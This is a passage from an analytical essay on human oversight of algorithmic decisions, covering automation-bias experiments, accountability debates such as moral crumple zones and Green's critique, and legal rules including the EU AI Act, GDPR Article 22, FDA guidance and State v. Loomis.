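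The officers never saw that the models disagreed, so the experiment doesn't test whether displaying uncertainty helps. It suggests that there was little over-reliance to reduce. The officers had recommendation letters that the models lacked, and the university used the scores to direct attention rather than as cut-offs. But admissions decisions have no right answer to compare them with, and officers who largely disregard a score will also disregard it when it is right. A direct test would show officers both scores in a random half of cases.

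### Warnings about bias

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tried telling people how biased an AI was. They asked 48 Americans without special expertise to decide parole cases based on real criminal records. Each person decided 8 cases alone, 16 with an AI's recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. By design, the recommendations were right half the time.

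People agreed with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, in 58.85% of cases without the chart and 56.61% with it, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.305). Combined with the accuracy figures, these rates imply that people followed about 49% of wrong recommendations without the chart and 47% with it, and about 68% of right ones without it and 66% with it. Any effect was tiny and about the same for right and wrong advice. The researchers had generated the bias figures at random, so people could not have used the chart to identify wrong recommendations. Usability scores fell from 73 to 65 out of 100.

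The paper mainly claims that the charts made decisions fairer. The average gap between a participant's accuracy on Black and white candidates fell from 27 percentage points when participants decided alone to 17 with the AI and 11 with the chart. But participants decided more cases at each successive stage, and small samples produce large gaps by chance. Someone with no bias who is right 60% of the time would show an average gap of about 27 points with four cases per group, 19 with eight and 14 with sixteen. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers of cases weren't a problem, but these figures suggest that they could explain the whole improvement.

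### Practising on failures

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests helping people form accurate expectations of how a system performs. One obvious way is to let them experience its failures, but the evidence that this works is mostly indirect.

Explanations improved people's accuracy when the AI was wrong about book reviews, but not in the other two tasks. Bansal and colleagues suspect this was because most people could see the AI's mistakes on the reviews and learned to rely on it less. But in Beck and colleagues' emissions task, whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong made no difference. People probably learn little from an AI's mistakes unless someone points them out. Those judging book reviews found out after each answer whether it was correct, while those in the emissions task had to spot the errors themselves.

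Seeing a model make mistakes can lead people to trust it too little. People have abandoned a statistical model after seeing it err, even though it had outperformed the human. Training should therefore teach people which kinds of cases a model gets wrong, not just that it makes mistakes. A doctor who learns that a program often misses melanomas without pigment can be wary of its judgment on lesions without pigment and keep trusting it on the rest.

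Employers can also plant known errors in live work. This raises *e*, which should make checking more worthwhile. Suppose a model errs in 10 of 1,000 cases and a hospital adds 50 cases with deliberately wrong outputs. The doctor then meets a wrong output in almost 6% of cases instead of 1%. The hospital can also estimate the share of errors she catches. If she catches 30 of the 50 planted errors, that share is 60%, give or take about 14 points.

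But she then has a false idea of how often the model is wrong. If the true error rate is 1%, the break-even ratio is 99. In 1,000 cases, a doctor who catches 60% of the errors corrects 6 outputs, so she does more harm than good if she overrides more than about 6 of the 990 right ones. The hospital should also measure how often she overrides right outputs, and tell her the true error rate.

Planting errors is also risky, because a false "low" rating could leave a real woman without protection. To prevent this, the software would have to reveal the planted error as soon as the officer confirmed the rating, or use old cases that nobody would act on. Old cases are safer, but experienced officers may recognise them.

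### Accountability and caseload

By the same formula, people should check the AI more when errors cost them more money. In another maze experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues paid 114 people either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer. If the AI is wrong one time in five, a perfect check is worth an average of 0.2 cents at the lower rate and 10 cents at the higher one. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers from the AI at the higher rate. The bonus rewarded correct answers, so it gave them no reason to reject good advice. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, a bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants had no clear effect, perhaps because most had little hope of winning it.

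Incentives may also explain why some laboratory studies find so much automation bias. According to the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), many of the studies that found this bias used online workers with no stake in the task, while studies in which experts did tasks similar to their usual work found much weaker evidence of it, or none. But experts also know more, so this comparison can't show that incentives made the difference. And the radiologists and pathologists described earlier were experts and still followed wrong advice.

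Employers can't pay officers per correct rating when nobody knows which ratings were correct, so they usually hold officers accountable by asking for reasons. Because asking for reasons only for overrides can discourage good overrides as well as bad ones, employers should also require reasons for a random sample of accepted ratings.

The case for limiting caseloads rests more on common sense than on experiments. *Stuck on Suggestions* suggests that the effect of time pressure may depend on the task. But the other remedies are only possible if reviewers have time for them. A 30-second pause would take all the time the reviewer in the earlier example had for each case. Over 1,000 cases, the pauses add up to more than eight hours, and without a lower caseload, those hours have to come out of the time for reading files or interviewing people.

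### Beyond the first session

Very little of this evidence covers more than one sitting. The meal experiment took 15 minutes on average, the review and law tasks about the same, the mazes about 20 minutes, and the parole study and diagnosis trial about an hour. With repeated use, people may get used to a pause and wait it out without thinking, or they may get better at using it, and these experiments can't show which.

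Field studies give some reason for pessimism. Judges in Kentucky gradually returned to their old habits after the bail reform, and judges in Virginia appeared to use risk scores less over time. But those studies tracked how judges used the scores and did not test a remedy for over-reliance. The admissions experiment lasted a whole season, but it did not test a remedy either, since it changed only which score officers saw.

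A hospital could test whether the pause's effect lasts by giving the pause to a random half of its doctors for a year. It would plant 200 old cases with wrong outputs among their work in the first month and another 200 in the last. Chance could produce a difference of about ten percentage points between the two months, so the hospital would probably notice if a rise in correct overrides from 30% to 45% had disappeared by the end of the year, but not if it had only halved.

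## Who answers for the decision, and what the law asks of a human overseer

A hospital might want a doctor to sign each decision even if its doctors seldom catch the model's mistakes. A patient harmed by a decision can then demand an explanation from a particular person, and the doctor may take more care because she knows she might have to give one. Critics reply that if she has no realistic chance of catching an error, her signature only determines in advance who will be blamed for it.

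The dispute matters because lawmakers rely heavily on human review. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes human review as quickly becoming the default safeguard in American plans for government AI, from the White House's National Policy Framework to state bills.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares people who work with automation to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When a complex system fails, the nearest operator may take the moral and legal blame, even if she had little control over what happened, and this protects the system at her expense.

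In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had reportedly been watching a television show on her phone. American accident investigators criticised her, and also Uber for doing too little to make sure its drivers were watching the road. Prosecutors charged the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but not the company.

The case is an imperfect example because the driver was herself at fault. But Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly, watching a machine that rarely needs help, and punishing her didn't fix that problem.

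A fairer way to judge an overseer is to compare her with competent people doing the same job. Suppose a hospital plants errors and finds that its careful reviewers catch 60% of them. A reviewer who misses one error may have been unlucky, since careful reviewers miss 40%. If she catches only 10%, she probably bears some responsibility, but if all her colleagues also catch only 10%, the responsibility probably lies with the manager who designed the job.

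Sometimes the organisation itself prevents good review. The EDPS gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian scheme that compared tax records with the incomes welfare recipients had reported and sent debt notices when they differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but management set targets for how many they issued, and many employees processed them without a proper review. Holding the clerk who handled each notice responsible would therefore have blamed the wrong person.

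People who want a named human to be accountable can accept most of this. They can name the manager who chose the system, the caseload and the targets, and hold the operator responsible only for what was in her power. The institution can pay compensation, as Spain's interior ministry did after the National Court held it liable for failing to protect a woman who was murdered.

### Green's case against oversight policies

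Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, makes a broader argument, which is about the rules that put people in these jobs. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments permit the use of algorithms on condition that people oversee them. Green surveyed 41 policies of this kind. Some restrict decisions made without any human, some insist that officials stay free to override, and some require "meaningful" human involvement.
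2. The condition protects the public only if overseers can notice bad outputs and correct them without spoiling good ones.
3. The evidence suggests that people can't do this reliably.
4. So the policies don't prevent the harm they are supposed to prevent.
5. They do make people feel safe. An agency can adopt a faulty or controversial tool because a human will check it, and the agency and the vendor can blame the human when it fails.

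If all five steps hold, a policy that requires human oversight can be worse than no policy, because it makes a weak system look acceptable.

The Allegheny County caseworkers and a minority of bail judges overrode algorithms with some skill, so it is too strong to say as a general rule that people can't oversee algorithms. But Green's argument depends only on the weaker claim that an agency can't assume its overseers will succeed, and the majority of the judges, who did not show that skill, are good evidence for it.

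The EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's research centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from an AI that wasn't. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

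The claim that oversight makes people accept bad tools is harder to test. Testing it requires knowing whether an agency would have rejected the same tool without a human to check it, and agencies rarely leave evidence of that. But some laws support the claim, because they regulate a system less strictly when a human reviews its output.

Green proposes a two-stage process in which agencies must prove that human oversight works rather than assume it. First, the agency must justify using an algorithm at all for a given decision and provide empirical evidence for the form of human oversight it proposes. Second, the public must be able to review these justifications, and a democratic body must approve them before the agency can use the system.

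This would have forced Spain's police to test whether officers notice wrongly low ratings before relying on officers to catch them. The drawback is that officials must justify using an algorithm but need no approval to decide without one, however bad their decisions are. The risk score in Grimon and Mills's trial seems to have made children safer, and a county that waited for proof would have delayed that benefit. It is probably best to approve a trial first and wider use later, since the trial provides the evidence Green wants.

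### Why not remove the human?

Where a decision needs human judgement and the agency can't show that its overseers supply it, Green's alternative is for the agency not to use the algorithm. Green does not conclude that the algorithm should decide alone, though that may seem more honest than keeping a reviewer who catches nothing.

Removing the human also removes someone the affected person can appeal to. A man whose benefits have stopped may have a document that was never entered into the program, and he needs to show it to somebody with the power to restart the payments. This is a good reason to have a person available, but that person need not be the one who approves every output. A separate appeals officer could spend an hour on each contested case, while a routine reviewer might have 30 seconds.

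Appeals can't fully replace checking, because they reveal only errors that somebody notices and has a reason to contest. A defendant has no reason to appeal a risk score that is wrongly low, and a patient whose cancer the model missed doesn't know there is anything to dispute. An agency that relied on appeals would therefore hear mostly about one kind of mistake, such as risk scores that are too high, and might adjust its system in the wrong direction.

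### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, covers "high-risk" systems, including many used in policing, courts, hiring and medicine. Their developers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
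- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely

The Act requires organisations that use the system, whether companies or public bodies, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. It doesn't make the individual overseer liable for missing an error, so in this respect it doesn't shift blame for the system's failures onto her, although national law or her employer still could.

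The item on automation bias is the weakest. The developer has to enable overseers to stay aware of this bias, but awareness may not change what they do. Wrong advice misled the doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial despite their training.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule where they consider it disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum work, which are the uses most likely to deprive someone of their liberty.

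The word "separately" is important. Suppose a system produces 1,000 matches, of which 100 are false, and each checker confirms 40% of the false matches and rejects 5% of the true ones.

| Who checks | False matches confirmed | True matches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 40 | 45 |
| Two people whose mistakes are independent | 16 | about 88 |
| Two people, the second always agreeing with the first | 40 | 45 |

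The EDPS distinguishes between checkers who work in sequence, where the second reviews the first's decision, and checkers who work in parallel without seeing each other's answers. Only the parallel design comes close to the middle row, but two people may both confuse a suspect with the same lookalike, so the real benefit will be smaller. Parallel checking also loses more true matches.

None of these duties applies yet. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as policing and courts, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* notes that the technical standards meant to explain how to comply are also late. These standards could still specify how to test human oversight.

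The Act may also treat a baseline more leniently than a competing model. Its list of high-risk uses includes police tools that assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime, which describes VioGén's purpose. But the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Article 14 might therefore not apply to a points scale with fixed weights, though it would apply to a learned model that did the same job. Officers would need to catch errors just as much with either tool.

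### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whether or not a system counts as AI. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the first two exceptions, people can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must provide suitable safeguards.

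European regulators have long held that having a clerk approve each result does not by itself keep a decision from being "solely" automated. Their guidance says that the review must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Green also describes guidance under which decisions may become solely automated if reviewers agree with the system too routinely.

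In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it. A German woman had been refused a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave her a poor score. The court rejected SCHUFA's argument that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to a refusal.

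The court worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe the woman no explanation of an automated decision, and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

It isn't obvious how this applies to VioGén, where officers reportedly accept the rating in 95% of cases. The police both produce the rating and act on it, so there is no gap between two organisations. Police work also mostly comes under a separate EU directive rather than the GDPR, though the directive has a similar rule on automated decisions. But it is still worth asking, as the court did, how much the decision depends on the score.

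A 95% acceptance rate doesn't show whether officers draw strongly on the score, because they might have chosen the same ratings without the software. A better measure is how often they give way when they disagree with it. Officers may only raise a rating, so the不 relevant disagreements are those where their own rating is higher. Suppose they record their own rating before seeing the software's, then raise the software's rating in 5% of all cases. If their own rating was higher in 20% of cases, they gave way in three-quarters of these disagreements and clearly draw strongly on the score. If it was higher in only 6%, they gave way in one-sixth, and the high acceptance rate mostly reflects agreement.

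The police could also test this by withholding the rating in randomly chosen cases until the officer has decided. Researchers did something similar in Dane County and found that seeing the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions, so she did not rely heavily on it, however often her decisions matched it.

Nobody has published such figures for VioGén. Given the heavy caseloads and the shortage of specialised officers, many of its ratings would probably meet the court's test. This wouldn't make the system illegal, since a law can authorise automated decisions with safeguards, but the ministry would have to provide those safeguards even though an officer has the final word.

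The EDPS reaches a similar practical conclusion in its 2025 paper, which proposes a "presumption of automation by default" where operators rely heavily on recommendations, under which the organisation should treat the system as if it were acting alone and provide effective oversight. The EDPS also warns against using operators as scapegoats. After a missed alert, investigators should ask why the system produced more alerts than anyone could handle, not only why the operator failed to respond. The paper also calls for standard measures of how well oversight works. It is not binding, because it is neither a legal interpretation nor official EDPS policy.

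Sargeant and colleagues argue that withholding a model's uncertain predictions and passing those cases to a human, instead of flagging the uncertainty, risks unlawful discrimination under Britain's Equality Act 2010 if it puts some groups at a disadvantage.

### Advice to American doctors

In the United States, whether medical software is regulated can depend on human review of its advice. Under a 2016 law, software that advises health professionals is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that it must be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them. Another is that it must not analyse medical images, so the AI systems used in breast screening are still devices.

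In the 2022 version of its guidance on applying these conditions, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned of automation bias. It said that people are more likely to over-rely on software that gives one specific answer instead of a list of options, and that urgency makes this worse because they have less time to consider alternatives. The FDA therefore treated many programs that gave a single diagnosis or supported urgent decisions as devices.

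The current version, from January 2026, is more permissive. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software merely because it gives a single recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This makes some sense, since inventing a second option would not make the advice safer. But the change does nothing to prevent a doctor from accepting the single answer without checking it.

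This law is some of the best evidence for Green's claim about false reassurance. The FDA looks less closely at a program because a doctor can review its reasoning, but the law doesn't require the developer to prove that doctors review it, or that they catch mistakes when they do. Article 22 of the GDPR is similar because its restrictions don't apply to decisions with real human involvement.

### Warnings to judges

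In 2013 the police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including fleeing from an officer. A commercial program called COMPAS rated his risk of reoffending as high, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis objected that he couldn't challenge the score because the company behind COMPAS kept its method secret.

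In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld a sentence from a judge who had considered a COMPAS risk score. Judges may consider such a score, but it can't determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The court also required any report containing a COMPAS score to carry written warnings that the method was secret, that the scores described groups and not individuals, that nobody had validated the program on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggested it might rate minority offenders too high.

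The warnings are accurate, but it is hard to see how a judge should use them. A judge warned that COMPAS overestimates the risk of some minority defendants still doesn't know by how much, or whether the defendant in front of her is one of them. She can ignore the warning, which changes nothing, or lower every minority defendant's score by a guess, which may correct some errors and create others. Daish and colleagues' experiment also gives little reason to expect such warnings to help, since charts of an AI's supposed bias barely changed how often people followed it.

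Requiring independent reasons is more useful because an appeal court can read them. But a judge can usually find reasons for a sentence after seeing the score. Loomis's judge said later that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. He may have been right, but people can be wrong about what influenced their decisions, as the pilots' false memories of an engine fire suggest.

The case also supports Green. The court accepted a secret program that nobody had validated locally, and it did so partly because a judge would keep the final say.

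### Proof or presence

None of these rules is satisfied by just anybody sitting at a screen, but they differ in how much they require beyond that.

| Rule | What the human must have or do | Must anyone prove that oversight catches errors? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | The ability to understand, override and stop the system | Oversight must be effective, but the article sets no measure or minimum |
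| GDPR, Article 22 | Real influence on the decision, if it is to fall outside the article | No, though the organisation must be able to show that the review is genuine |
| US law on clinical software | A chance to review the basis of the advice | No |
| *State v. Loomis* | Written warnings and independent reasons for the sentence | No |
| EDPS paper (not binding) | Time, training, authority and suitable intentions | It recommends audits and standard measures |

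The AI Act comes closest to demanding evidence that oversight works, but its effect will depend largely on how regulators interpret "effectively". If they accept training certificates and a working stop button, the Act will only ensure that a qualified person is present. If they ask how often overseers correct wrong outputs and how often they wrongly override correct ones, organisations will have to measure both rates.

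Airports already collect part of this information. Their X-ray machines can insert images of weapons into the scans of passengers' bags at unpredictable moments, then show the screener whether she caught them. The EDPS recommends the technique for keeping overseers alert, and it also gives the airport a detection rate for each screener. A police force could do the same with old cases, as long as it included some with correct ratings. Otherwise an officer could get a perfect score by raising every rating.
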